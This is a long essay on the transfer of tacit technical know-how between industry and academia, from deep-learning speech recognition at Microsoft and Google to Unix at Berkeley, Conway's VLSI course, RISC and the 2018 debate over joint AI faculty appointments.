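| Switchboard, first test set | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32% |
| Switchboard, second test set | Microsoft | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 32% |
| Bing voice search | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
| Google Voice Input | Google | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23% |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |
| English broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |

Google's older voice system had far more training data than the network that beat it, so the 23 percent figure probably understates the network's benefit. On Switchboard, the network also matched an elaborate older system that was trained on 2,000 hours of speech and adapted to each speaker.

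The smallest gains came on YouTube and broadcast news, where the older systems already adapted to the speaker. Networks seem to learn much of this adaptation in training. Deng and colleagues found that adjusting a network to individual speakers helped surprisingly little, and that networks worked better with less processed descriptions of the sound. Much of what the companies knew about preparing speech for mixture models therefore became less useful when networks arrived, while their knowledge of senones and decoders became more useful.

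The Switchboard experiments also give some idea of where the gains came from. On the first test set, a network with one hidden layer that took a single frame as input got 29.4 percent of words wrong, which was worse than the mixtures. Adding the five frames on either side reduced this to 25.7 percent, and using seven pretrained layers with roughly the same number of parameters reduced it to 19.6 percent. Better labels and the removal of unimportant connections accounted for the last point or so. All of these networks had senones as outputs, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much senones contributed. On voice search, though, senones were clearly better than basic sounds.

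Pretraining, the part of the method most closely associated with Toronto, improved results on Switchboard by less than one percentage point. With senones (tied triphone states) as outputs, even a network with two hidden layers and no pretraining could beat the best Gaussian mixture models.

The technology soon reached customers. Microsoft Research announced that the company's audio and video indexing service would use the new algorithms, and described this as the first commercial release of speech recognition based on a deep neural network. Google's version improved recognition on Android phones in 2012.

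### What the people added

If the companies had needed only the published technique, Toronto's contribution would look small in hindsight. Pretraining had been in print since 2006, and engineers later found that they could get nearly the same effect by carefully choosing the sizes of the random starting weights, although nobody knew this in 2009.

Companies could not have learned from the early papers which parts of the method mattered. The first networks to beat Gaussian mixture models all followed much the same recipe, and Deng and colleagues write that it rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses without much evidence". Training was too slow for researchers to test the guesses one at a time. A company working from the papers would have had to copy everything, including the unnecessary parts, much as one of Collins's laser laboratories tried to machine its electrodes to a needless precision.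 Dahl and Mohamed did not know which parts mattered either, but they had trained many such networks and could presumably recognise one that was learning badly.

In 2013, Deng and colleagues still considered it a major barrier that choosing a network's settings took "considerable skill and experience". The best value of one setting depends on the others, and every trial takes a lot of computation. Hinton and colleagues, however, reported that a wide range of network sizes and depths worked almost equally well on TIMIT. Both can be true if experts start within the range where the details hardly matter and newcomers don't. Groups in Toronto and Montreal were already developing programs to search for good settings automatically, so this part of the know-how was starting to be codified within about three years of Dahl's internship.

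The visitors also brought conviction. In a slide that Deng reproduces, Hinton recalls a belief in the field that deep networks could not be trained, strong enough to keep papers out of good conferences and journals. In his Nobel lecture, he compared the pretraining method to an enzyme because it helped the field move to the opposite belief and was then no longer needed. Similarly, the Glasgow physicists came to trust the Russian sapphire measurements before they could repeat them. A company is more likely to commit months of work to an unpopular method if someone who has made it work is present.

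Microsoft clearly retained knowledge from Dahl's visit after it ended. Seide, Yu and their colleague Gang Li wrote the Switchboard paper, and Dahl was not an author. They adapted the software to handle more data, applied the voice-search project's training recipe unchanged, and achieved the largest gain in the comparison. This is learning by hiring in the strict sense, because it goes beyond the recruit's own output, and it happened within nine months of his arrival. The know-how also became portable quickly. By the time Seide heard about the work in a talk, the recipe and the tool already existed.

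### Would joint work have been enough?

Much of the case suggests that deep networks would have spread to companies' speech products even without researchers moving from universities. Hinton and Deng renewed their contact at a conference, and the first promising results came from Toronto, using public data. Microsoft's permanent staff proposed using senones. IBM's team pretrained its network with a recipe similar to the one in the voice-search paper, though Mohamed had links with IBM, so the team may not have relied on the paper alone. By 2013, Deng could list Baidu, iFlytek and Nuance among the companies using deep networks for voice search, and the Toronto group was too small to have staffed the whole industry.

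The timing suggests that Dahl's presence at Microsoft helped. Deng had been in touch with Hinton since 2008 and had been experimenting since early 2009, but the breakthrough on a commercial task came about two months after Dahl arrived. At Microsoft, Dahl could work with the company's own recordings and decoder, which would have been hard to send to Toronto, and could question the people who understood them. Yu's team could also watch him train a network.

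But Deng also credits graphics chips that researchers could program for general calculation, which Nvidia's software had made practical by 2008, and the large collections of labelled speech that companies had built up. Dahl's skill would have been much less useful in 2010 without these chips and data, and once they were available, someone else would probably have succeeded before long. No similar company worked on the same problem with the same equipment but without visitors, so nobody can say how much time the visits saved.

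Close contact probably made the change happen sooner, without anyone having to move permanently. Hinton kept his professorship and Dahl came as an intern, an arrangement that companies use widely. As in the sapphire case, a short stay was enough because the hosts were already specialists.

### DNNresearch

In March 2013, Google went further and bought DNNresearch, a company Hinton had founded the year before with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Google did not disclose the price, according to *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013). The group had greatly improved object recognition in images, according to Engadget's *Google acquires neural network startup that may help it hone speech recognition* (2013). Both students moved to Google, and Hinton divided his time between the company and teaching. He worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023, according to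 his University of Toronto biography.

Google was already using deep learning before this purchase. It had put deep networks into its speech service the year before, and its engineers had built DistBelief, a system for training large networks across many machines. The company also knew unusually well what it was buying, because it had seen what one of Hinton's Toronto students could do with Google's own data.

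The company was also at most fifteen months old, so it can't have had many products or customers. Google presumably paid mainly for the three founders and what they might do next. Unlike separate job offers, a purchase like this moves a group that already works together, which gives Collins's collective tacit knowledge, the kind that no single member holds, a better chance of surviving. It is hard to tell whether it survived here, since Hinton stayed partly in Toronto and the two students joined a much larger organisation with its own ways of working.

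### Mathematicians and economists in 2026

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal. Minutes later he told a press conference, "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI in their safety division very soon" (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). He is on leave from the university.

Tsimerman's statement establishes his employer, his division and the type of arrangement, but does not name a project or explain what he expected to contribute. As a pure mathematician, he might help OpenAI prove things about its models or turn vague worries about safety into precise questions, which is one of the skills theorists bring, but this is a guess. Tiku lists better pay, large computing resources and access to data as attractions for academics in general, which doesn't show that any of them motivated Tsimerman.

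The effect of Tsimerman's move will also be harder to see than the effect of Dahl's. Dahl arrived with a specific method, joined a team that already wanted it, and worked on a task where the error rate would show within weeks whether it helped. Safety research has few measures as clear as that. If Tsimerman's main contribution is to talk colleagues out of a bad approach, it may never appear in a paper.

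Companies have recruited economists on similar terms. Between May and July 2026, Google hired Alexander Imas, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones and Anton Korinek. All three are professors who study the economic effects of AI, and all are on leave from their universities. Tiku reports that they will help produce research for decision-makers in government and business. They bring academic methods to the companies' research and public advice, so any effect on products would be indirect.

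A company's data may also suit economists less well than Microsoft's recordings suited Dahl, who needed labelled speech to train a deep network. Economists who want to know whether AI will replace workers get records of what people type into a chatbot. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that researchers cannot tell from such records whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. She said they would have to watch a company redesign its whole way of working.

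## From companies into universities: how engineering practice reached basic research

Know-how also moves from companies into universities. The best-documented cases in computing come from the 1970s, when a programmer from Bell Labs taught for a year at the University of California, Berkeley, an engineer from Xerox taught a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a Berkeley professor spent a few months at a computer manufacturer. All three later described what they did, though other people's accounts sometimes differ. Recent moves from AI companies are much less well documented.

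### Ken Thompson's year at Berkeley

Unix is an operating system, the software that shares a computer's processor, memory and disks among its users. Ken Thompson wrote most of the first version in the summer of 1969 at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. He recalled in TUHS's *Interview with Ken Thompson, 9-6-89* (1989) that he gave himself a week each for the core of the system, the command interpreter, the editor and the assembler.

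Berkeley was running Unix before Thompson arrived there. According to McKusick's *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (1999), Bob Fabry, a Berkeley professor, heard Thompson and Dennis Ritchie present the first paper on the system in November 1973. A graduate student installed it from a tape in January 1974, and it began to crash in strange ways. Thompson would telephone the machine room from New Jersey and have the student push the handset into a modem so that he could examine the crashed system remotely. Many of the crashes came from a disk controller that did not reliably work as documented. Thompson had seldom seen a machine with two disks on one controller, so he can't have known the cause in advance, but he knew how to look for it.

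In the autumn of 1975, Ken Thompson returned to Berkeley, where he had studied, as a visiting professor for a year, with no plan to spread Unix. He told an interviewer that the system had become "ponderous" and he wanted to get away from it, and that people at Bell Labs would treat him as indispensable for as long as he was there.

He passed on what he knew by working alongside people. He worked with Jeff Schriebman and Bob Kridle to get the latest version running on a new, larger computer. He also put together a system for writing programs in Pascal. Two new graduate students, Bill Joy and Chuck Haley, took it over and improved it until other students preferred it to anything else.

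Thompson also went through the source code of the Unix kernel, the core of the system, with a group of graduate students. Kridle, who taped some of the sessions, remembered an informal seminar of about six weeks. *A Unix Code Walkthrough by Ken Thompson* (Toomey, 2024) announced that the recordings were online. While writing a book that covers these events, Reed (2015) heard from Fabry and from Eric Allman, another participant, that Thompson used a copy of the code annotated by John Lions, a lecturer in Australia. The students could therefore read a printed explanation of the code and question the programmer about it. Reed believes that Lions's notes date from May 1976, which would put the readings near the end of Thompson's stay.

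Berkeley researchers were already building on Unix and distributing what they built a year before Thompson came. According to McKusick, a database project called INGRES had been running Unix on its own computer since the spring of 1974 and had been sending its software to other institutions since that autumn. Thompson's account leaves out this project. He said that Berkeley had one Unix machine when he arrived, shared with the statisticians, and that Unix was in almost every computing course when he left.

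His influence is easiest to trace through the Pascal system. Joy and Haley had worked on how it handled programmers' errors, and other institutions heard about this and asked for copies. Early in 1977 Joy put the Pascal system and a text editor on a tape and called it the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD. He sent out about thirty copies in a year.

Knowledge of the kernel spread less directly. McKusick writes that Joy and Haley began to explore it only after Thompson had left, supervised by Schriebman, who had installed the system with Thompson. Berkeley then had someone of its own who could teach the kernel. A student named Ozalp Babaoglu later designed a way for Unix to run programs larger than the computer's memory, which a computer algebra group needed, and asked Joy for help with the intricacies of the kernel. Their version was in regular use by January 1979.

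That work made Berkeley Unix a research tool for the whole country. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted its contractors to share software and chose Unix as the common system. From April 1980 it paid Berkeley to extend Unix. The version released in August 1983, which had a faster file system and built-in networking, went to more than 1,000 licensed sites in eighteen months. Most companies selling Unix computers shipped it rather than AT&T's version, so the know-how went back into industry with Berkeley's additions.

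The accounts disagree about when Thompson left Berkeley and when Version 6 of Unix was installed there. McKusick, who had not yet come to Berkeley, writes that Thompson installed it when he arrived and left at the end of the summer of 1976. Thompson told Reed that he left right after the June exams, and another history puts the upgrade after his departure. These differences of a few months matter less here than Thompson's 1989 recollection that most of the well-known names in Berkeley Unix had been his students. He gave himself too much credit, because McKusick, who wrote the faster file system, arrived too late to be taught by him.

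Berkeley would probably have done serious work on Unix without Thompson's visit, since it had the tape, the machines and an enthusiastic professor. But it might well have lacked the Pascal system that prompted the first distribution, and its students would have had to learn the kernel from printed material.

### Lynn Conway's course at MIT

In the mid-1970s, engineers could put thousands of transistors on a chip, which they called very-large-scale integration (VLSI), but hardly anyone outside the chip companies knew how to design such a chip or could get one made. Lynn Conway helped change that with a university course. In her memoir, *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, Conway (2012) describes where her know-how came from.

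At IBM in the 1960s she had worked on a secret supercomputer project, where she saw specialists in computer architecture, logic, circuits and packaging each perfect their own part and toss it "over the wall" to the next group. She solved a problem that senior colleagues could not by thinking about all the levels together. IBM fired her in 1968 after she told the company about her gender transition, and it also cancelled the machine. She started again as a contract programmer, designed a processor at Memorex, and joined Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, PARC, in 1973.

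From 1976 Conway worked with Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Mead consulted for Intel, had access to its projects, and had taught the industry's circuit methods to students since 1971. Some company practice had therefore reached Caltech through his consulting before Conway was involved. Mead taught her circuits and manufacturing, and she taught him computer architecture and how to organise the design of a complex machine.

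They then decided what a designer could do without. Every manufacturing process came with rules on how thin a wire could be and how close to its neighbour, and engineers wrote these up in books that often ran to 40 pages or more and went out of date with each new process. Conway replaced the lengths with ratios. For a given process, she took the largest of the minimum widths, gaps and overlaps and called half of it λ (lambda). All the rules then became multiples of λ:

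- wires in the metal layer are at least 3λ wide and 3λ apart
- wires in the two layers below it are at least 2λ wide and 2λ apart

The process that made the first students' chips had a λ of 3 micrometres, so a metal wire had to be at least 9 micrometres wide. A year later λ was 2.5 micrometres and the minimum width was 7.5 micrometres, but nobody had to redraw anything because the designs were drawn in units of λ. The rules fitted on two pages. They wasted some space on the chip, which students, unlike manufacturers, would not mind.

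In autumn 1978 Conway went to MIT for one term to teach the method to 32 students, with nine staff members sitting in. She was shy and afraid of getting tongue-tied, so she wrote out every lecture in full, including each drawing and calculation. Few experts write down so much of what they would normally say aloud. Her hundreds of pages of notes later became a guide for other teachers, and she says that they, rather than the textbook she was writing with Mead, were the first full account of the method.

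The students had seven weeks of lectures and seven weeks to design a chip. On 6 December their 19 designs went to PARC over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Conway's group merged the designs to spread the cost of manufacture. Two outside companies made the chips, and the students had them on 18 January 1979. Jim Cherry's design, which mirrored and rotated images in memory, worked completely. Guy Steele had attempted an entire processor for the programming language LISP, and only three small wiring errors stopped it from working.

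Conway had now taught the method successfully once, in person. In her published lecture *The MPC Adventures*, Conway (1981) recalls asking next, "Can it be transported without one of the principals running the course?" Her colleagues taught a short version at PARC and videotaped it. In the summer of 1979 they used the tapes to train university teachers, who took her notes home as a script. PARC then promised to have the students' designs made into chips. The runs were called MPC79 and MPC580, after the "multi-project chips" that the designs shared.

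| Run | Design deadline | Institutions | Designs | Designers | Days until chips were ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT course | 6 December 1978 | 1 | 19 | 32 students enrolled | 43 |
| MPC79 | 4 December 1979 | 12 | 82 | 124 | 29 |
| MPC580 | 30 May 1980 | 15 | 171 | more than 250 | 37 to 47 |

A prototype normally cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months. In MPC79 each one cost a few hundred dollars.

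Participation in the first run was uneven. Conway's breakdown by university accounts for 79 of the 82 designs in MPC79, and 58 of those came from MIT, Caltech and Stanford. Three of the twelve universities have no designs listed. MIT had been Conway's host, Mead taught at Caltech, and Stanford was close enough to PARC for people to drop in. Jim Clark, a young Stanford professor, asked if he could hang around at PARC to learn chip design. Six months later, all twelve universities sent designs, and the leading three supplied 64 of the 150 in the breakdown. The University of Colorado went from one design to twelve.

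This looks like what the economists sceptical about tacit knowledge would predict, that personal contact matters most while a method is new and documents catch up later. But the leading three also had large classes, and not every university taught the course in the same term. The University of Washington fits the pattern badly. Mead had helped train teachers there in the summer of 1979, but it produced only one design that autumn, then fifteen in the spring.

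Research followed quickly. Clark's chip for MPC79 was a prototype of the Geometry Engine, which performed the calculations for three-dimensional graphics and became the basis of his company, Silicon Graphics. Ron Rivest, a theorist at MIT, took the course, did a small project for MPC79 and then designed an encryption chip with colleagues for MPC580. Conway's memoir places the encryption chip in MPC79, but her lecture, given within a year of the event, is more likely to be right. At MIT, Clark Baker wrote a program that worked out from a finished drawing which circuit the chip would contain, so that designers could compare it with the one they intended. Such checks became standard in industrial chip design.

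MIT also kept the know-how after Conway left. Jonathan Allen, the professor who had arranged her visit, taught the course himself the following autumn and later did research on VLSI systems, according to her archive at the University of Michigan. About 12 universities offered such courses in 1979–80 and more than 80 did a year later. Conway's timeline gives 113 for 1982–83, and her memoir gives 120 for about the same time.

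Conway is the main source for her own success, and her memoir is partly an attempt to recover credit that she felt had gone to Mead. The figures for the two runs are more reliable than that suggests, because she presented them in 1981 at a Caltech conference, where people who had taken part could have objected. It is harder to judge how much her presence at MIT added, because the course depended just as much on a textbook, a network and a way to get chips made cheaply. The know-how she brought had also been simplified over the previous two years. A visitor who taught industry practice as it stood, with its 40 pages of rules, would surely have ended up with fewer working chips.

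### David Patterson's months at Digital

David Patterson, a professor at Berkeley, went to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in the autumn of 1979. DEC made the VAX, the computer for which Babaoglu and Joy had just extended Unix.

The VAX carried out its many complicated instructions by running microcode, small programs stored inside the processor. As Patterson explains on the blog Computer Architecture Today, a line of microcode might be 50 to 100 bits wide, with each bit controlling one wire, and a processor might contain 1,000 to 4,000 lines. At the upper end, engineers had about 400,000 bits to get right. Patterson had written his doctoral thesis on proving microcode correct, and DEC invited him to help with the bugs in the VAX.

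He was struck by how hard it was to debug the microcode of such a complicated machine. Manufacturers have little reason to publish their struggles with bugs, so an academic who only read the manuals could easily have missed this. Back at Berkeley, he wrote a paper about microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip. It argued that if their makers copied the big microprograms of larger computers, they would need a way to repair faulty chips after selling them, according to a report on the blog of Cadence, a chip-design software company. The paper was rejected, evidently because a reviewer or editor disagreed.

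According to the same report, a fifth of the VAX's instructions took up 60 percent of its microcode but accounted for only 0.2 percent of its running time. If a designer removed those instructions and left their work to ordinary software that took five times as long, the 0.2 percent would become 1 percent. Programs would run less than 1 percent slower, and most of the microcode, with its bugs, would be gone.

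Abort Retry Fail's *A Short History of Berkeley RISC* says that Patterson saw at DEC that a simpler instruction set would reduce the bugs, and took the idea straight back to Berkeley. There he and his colleague Carlo Séquin had students explore a reduced instruction set computer, or RISC, with only simple instructions. Their first chip, RISC I, had 44,500 transistors. Once the team had corrected its small faults, the design beat the VAX on almost every realistic test, according to ETHW's *First RISC (Reduced Instruction-Set Computing) Microprocessor 1980-1982*. The team did not apply for patents. In 1987 Sun Microsystems, which Joy had joined in 1982, released a commercial processor based on the idea, with Patterson as a consultant.

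The few months at DEC were only one source for this work. Conway reports that, according to Séquin, it also owed something to a private communication from John Cocke about the 801, an experimental processor that IBM had not yet described in public. Unpublished experience from two companies thus reached the project, through a visit and through personal contact. Séquin had also been a consultant at PARC since 1977 and had taught from the first draft chapters of Conway and Mead's textbook that autumn. Without that experience, Berkeley's students could have had the idea of RISC but no way to turn it into a chip.

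Patterson's example also shows that a visitor doesn't have to bring back a company's methods. DEC's engineers were very good at writing microcode, but what he learned from them gave him a reason to stop writing it.

### Researchers who left industrial laboratories for AI faculties

Thompson, Conway and Patterson all visibly influenced other people's work. Joy distributed an improved version of Thompson's Pascal system, Allen taught Conway's course, and Berkeley students designed RISC chips. Many people in AI have also moved from companies to universities, but similar evidence of their influence is much harder to find.

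Bell Labs was a centre of machine learning research in the 1990s, and some of its leading researchers left for universities when AT&T cut back on research in the early 2000s. Robert Schapire went to Princeton and Michael Kearns to the University of Pennsylvania. Yann LeCun went to New York University after a short time at the electronics company NEC.

LeCun's case is the most suggestive of the three. His group at Bell Labs had built neural networks that read handwritten amounts on bank cheques, so he knew what such a network needed to work every day for a paying customer. He continued developing the same family of networks at New York University, but this shows only that his knowledge moved with him. Showing that company practice spread to others would require lecture notes that teach it, or former students who describe testing methods they would not have learned elsewhere.

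Kaiming He moved from Meta to MIT in 2024. He is best known for residual networks, a 2015 design that made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers. Anyone can use the design from the paper, so MIT did not need to hire him to use it. His students may well be learning how he chooses an experiment and when he gives up on one, but the move alone is not evidence that they are. Some of what he learned at Meta may also be of little use in a university with much less computing power.

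Much company engineering has reached university AI research through software, without anyone moving between the two. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* that the first software frameworks for deep learning, Theano and Caffe, came from universities, while the most popular ones by 2021, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook. A student who trains a network in PyTorch relies on years of decisions by professional engineers without having to speak to any of them. By contrast, Berkeley needed Thompson's help by telephone with its first Unix tape.

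Academics also had easier ways to talk to people in companies. *The Future of Computing Research*, a report on a meeting of American academics and industry researchers by Boules, Douglas and colleagues (2016), describes how the older industrial laboratories let their staff publish openly and go to academic conferences. It offers the hypothesis that this contact reduced the need to transfer knowledge by hiring. Half the respondents to a survey for the meeting had some kind of paid consulting arrangement. Mead had learned Intel's methods through consulting. The respondents may not be typical, but consulting is clearly common, and studies that track changes of employer miss it.

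### How many come back, and who they are

Jurowetzki and colleagues made what they believed was the first comprehensive count of moves between universities and companies in AI. They collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and used the employers listed on them to track researchers' careers. More researchers moved from universities to companies than the other way, and the gap was growing. They called the number who moved from companies to universities "non-trivial" and suggested that some academics try a company, dislike it and go back, though they did not test this.

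Their main analysis covers about 60,700 researchers whose work they could follow for at least five years. Of these, 89 percent had published only from universities and other non-commercial institutions, 3 percent only from companies, and 8 percent had started outside industry and moved into it. That 8 percent includes people who later returned, because the analysis has no separate category for them.

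It also leaves out short stays. It assigns each researcher one employer a year, the one listed on most of that year's papers, so that internships and visits do not count as job changes. That makes sense for a study of brain drain, but it would probably have missed Conway's one term at MIT and Patterson's few months at DEC. It could have missed Thompson too, if he had published little from Berkeley. The size of the return flow is therefore a poor guide to how much know-how comes back.

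A later count, in Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, shows that the share of new AI faculty in the United States and Canada who came from industry fell from 13 percent in 2019 to 11 percent in 2021 and 7 percent in 2022. The number of people arriving from companies could have held steady if universities were hiring more new graduates. Even then, a smaller proportion of a department's new colleagues would, on average, have had company experience to share.

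Whether such colleagues do better research is hard to establish. In the best-known study, James Dietz and Barry Bozeman (2005) examined the CVs of about 1,200 scientists and engineers at American university research centres. Those with more industry experience tended to have more patents, but not more papers. The result is plausible, since a company is an obvious place to learn about patents. But the study covers many fields besides computing, and neither patents nor papers would have captured much of what Thompson did at Berkeley, where the RISC team chose not to patent its design.

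The bigger problem is that people with industry experience differed from their colleagues before they joined a company. Someone who enjoys building things that work may take a job in industry and later file patents that they would have filed without the job. Universities also tend to hire from companies only people who kept publishing there, which few companies make easy.

This selection can be strong in AI, at least among researchers moving the other way, from universities into companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that those who moved averaged 4.2 on their measure of citations, compared with 1.3 for those who stayed. Some of those citations came after the move, but the study also found that highly cited academics were more likely to leave. If some of these academics later return and do excellent work, anyone making a simple comparison will credit the company with talent they already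 had.

Jurowetzki and colleagues dealt with this by pairing each researcher who left with one who stayed, matched on field, publications, citations and gender. The same could be done for academics who come back, but a good match would be hard to find for someone like Patterson. DEC invited him because he had written a thesis on microcode, so a fair comparison would need another professor who knew as much about microcode but whom no manufacturer had asked for help.

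## Internships, leaves and joint appointments

The moves by Thompson, Conway and Patterson were all temporary. Researchers who go back and forth can keep their know-how current, whereas what someone brings from a job they have left for good soon ages in a fast-moving field. They can also explore a question from one workplace at the other. The gaps between visits can help too. The Glasgow physicists kept trying their measurement between the Moscow physicist's visits, so they presumably had better questions for him each time.

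But a researcher with two employers can give less attention to each. Both employers may claim the same idea, and she learns things at one that she has promised not to mention at the other. The contract largely determines how serious these problems are.

### Internships

A company usually pays its interns and owns whatever they produce there. Interns can typically publish only with the company's approval, and they leave its code and data behind. But they keep a sense of how a very large system behaves in daily use, which few university laboratories could give them.

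Dahl's internship at Microsoft mainly helped the company, but an internship can also change what a university group works on. Jason Flinn, then a professor at the University of Michigan, described such a case in an account published by Facebook (2020). His doctoral student Michael Chow interned at Facebook, and the two wrote a paper with its engineers about tracing delays in large websites. When someone opens a page, programs on many machines each do part of the work, and engineers need to know which steps wait for which. Chow and his colleagues inferred this from a huge number of records of past requests, instead of marking up every program by hand. Their program first assumed every possible dependency between steps, then dropped each one that a record contradicted. Few false dependencies would survive a million records, though many would survive a hundred by chance. A university group could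 have thought of this method but had no website busy enough to supply the records.

Chow then did a second internship, with another of Flinn's students, Kaushik Veeraraghavan, which led to another paper in 2016. Flinn spent his sabbatical at Facebook in 2018. One student's internship had started an exchange among the same few people that lasted for years. Flinn's account appeared on the company's own website, though, and companies have little reason to publicise internships that produced little.

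France has a longer version of the internship, called CIFRE, in which a company employs a doctoral student while a university supervises the thesis. Facebook AI Research (FAIR) increased its number of CIFRE students in Paris from 15 to 40, according to Facebook (2018). A CIFRE student has years to absorb the company's practices, but needs its consent to publish much of the thesis.

### Sabbaticals and leaves

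A university keeps paying a professor on sabbatical, often full salary for half a year or half salary for a full year. During an unpaid leave, the company pays her and the university only keeps her post open. A professor on leave normally works under the same secrecy and ownership rules as the company's other staff. Her students may have only occasional calls with her or need to find another supervisor.

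Visiting researchers can sign away more rights than they realise. In the late 1980s Stanford sent Mark Holodniy, a research fellow, to the biotechnology company Cetus to learn PCR, a technique for copying DNA. He had agreed to assign his inventions to Stanford in future, but at Cetus he signed a visitor's form that assigned them to the company at once. During nine months there he worked out a way to measure HIV in blood, which he later tested at Stanford, and the university patented it. Stanford later sued Roche, which had bought Cetus's PCR business, and lost, a result the US Supreme Court upheld in 2011. Holodniy brought the PCR know-how back to Stanford, but the company kept a share of the rights to what he developed with it. The case comes from medicine, but a visitor to an AI company faces the same risk if the company's form has similar wording.

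American universities commonly grant unpaid leave a year at a time and are reluctant to extend it much beyond two years. A department can't permanently replace a professor who may come back, so it has to cover her courses with temporary teachers or drop them. The limit forces the professor to choose between returning and resigning.

Some researchers have chosen to return to their universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), a study of AI researchers' careers, mentions Fei-Fei Li, who took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud. She started in January 2017 and returned to Stanford in the autumn of 2018. Andrew Moore succeeded her at Google. He had previously worked there for eight years before returning to Carnegie Mellon University as dean of computer science, and he left the university again to take the job.

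### The 2018 dispute over joint appointments

In July 2018 Facebook (now Meta) announced that it was hiring more professors who would keep their university posts. One of them, Jessica Hodgins, would lead a new laboratory in Pittsburgh while working part-time at Carnegie Mellon (Fortune, 2018). Her Carnegie Mellon colleague Abhinav Gupta would join her at the laboratory (Spice, *Hodgins, Gupta Join Facebook AI Research*, 2018). By September the company had at least a dozen AI researchers in such roles (Axios, *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*, 2018).

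In a joint appointment, each employer typically pays for its share of the person's time, but ownership of her ideas is harder to divide. A company wants a professor because her research is close to its own, so her two jobs cover much the same subject, and both employers may have a claim to an idea she has outside work.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, argued for these appointments in the July announcement. He wrote that FAIR's researchers controlled their own agenda, and that joint appointees could keep teaching, advising students and publishing regularly. Students would gain collaborators and enough computing power for large experiments. Facebook was also giving millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money. He compared the model to medicine, law and business, where many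 professors also practise. He told Fortune that professors got engineering support they would otherwise lack, and that Facebook had to "get the talent where it is", since not everyone would move to a city with a Facebook laboratory.

Ben Recht and Alexei Efros of Berkeley and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois replied in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". They argued that the model harms students and holds back research and innovation, and that people cannot divide their attention the way a computer divides its time.

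Part of the dispute was over how researchers should divide their time. LeCun spent 80 percent of his at Facebook, which in a five-day week leaves one day for a university. Many American universities let professors consult for companies about one day a week, so his arrangement reversed the usual split. Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, suggested half and half. Every critic who spoke to Axios would have preferred companies to fund academic research directly, for example by endowing chairs. Such funding would not have transferred any know-how, but neither side said much about this.

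The timing was bad for Facebook because it had emerged earlier that year that data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica through Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic. Matthews (2018), in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*, asked whether joint posts might be a more defensible way for universities and technology companies to work together. A joint appointment at least gives the university a written record of the relationship.

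### How the claims have held up

LeCun's claim about publishing was fair when he made it. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined FAIR that year, told Axios that researchers there could publish results that reflected badly on the company. Facebook was more cautious with its own data, keeping the right to veto or edit papers by academics who received it, according to Bloomberg's *If You're a Facebook User, You're a Research Subject*. None of the professors Bloomberg interviewed knew of a paper that Facebook had stopped. But Dean Eckles, who had left the company for MIT, said that without a guaranteed right to publish, researchers avoid work that might be critical. If he is right, the lack of vetoes is weak evidence of freedom, because researchers avoid the work that Facebook would be most likely to veto.

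Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reports that academics who joined companies were generally understood to be free to publish, but that company publishing has dropped as competition has grown. Universities had built joint appointments on a policy that companies could change on their own. This supports the critics, even though LeCun described the 2018 policy accurately.

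Secrecy also limits what a joint appointee can teach. Suppose a professor knows from her company work that a promising method fails on large models. She can steer a student away from it, but she may not be allowed to say why. The student saves a year of work but doesn't learn how to recognise the next such method, which is the more valuable part of the know-how.

The best evidence for LeCun's view on students comes from Berkeley, Recht's and Efros's own university. In 2019 it set up a programme in which its students and faculty worked with researchers from Facebook, Google, Amazon and two other companies, and were expected to publish all the research and release the code. Facebook AI (2019) says that professors with joint appointments greatly helped to create the programme. This is a company's account of its own programme, and it doesn't show how much time students got with a supervisor who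 was away for most of the week. A fair test would compare the students of joint appointees with those of similar professors who turned down such offers.

The two sides also disagreed about how many people Facebook was taking. LeCun told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the company regarded universities as partners and was not raiding them, and Facebook told Axios that it avoided hiring too many people from any one faculty. But a critic told GeekWire that Facebook had tried to recruit all the language-processing faculty in one computer science department, and believed the original offers were for 80 percent of their time. Both accounts could be true if most of the professors declined. The Allen Institute was hiring professors from the University of Washington and letting its researchers keep their university posts, so non-profits also used joint appointments to compete for professors.

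LeCun's comparison with medicine is weaker than it sounds. A medical professor often treats patients in a teaching hospital, where students can follow her, but most of LeCun's students could not follow him into Facebook. Medical schools are also wary of outside employers. Harvard Medical School requires faculty to disclose every outside job, paid or not, because loyalty to a company may influence their judgement in teaching and research.

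The effect on research is harder to judge because both harm and benefit are plausible. A company's interests can push a researcher towards applied problems of less scientific importance, as Yue (2023) notes, but the company can also supply engineers, data and technical problems that she would not otherwise have known about. The problems matter most for tacit knowledge. Patterson's work on simpler processors, for example, grew partly out of the bugs he had seen at DEC. He was free to publish an argument against the way DEC built its computers, but a joint appointee might hesitate to publish one against a company that pays most of her salary.

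It is unclear whether joint appointments are as common as they were. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some professors said that companies and universities arrange them as often as before. Others disagreed, including one at New York University who blamed competition for talent. *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the careers study, describes a rise in income from second jobs, but a second job may be a few days of consulting rather than a joint appointment.

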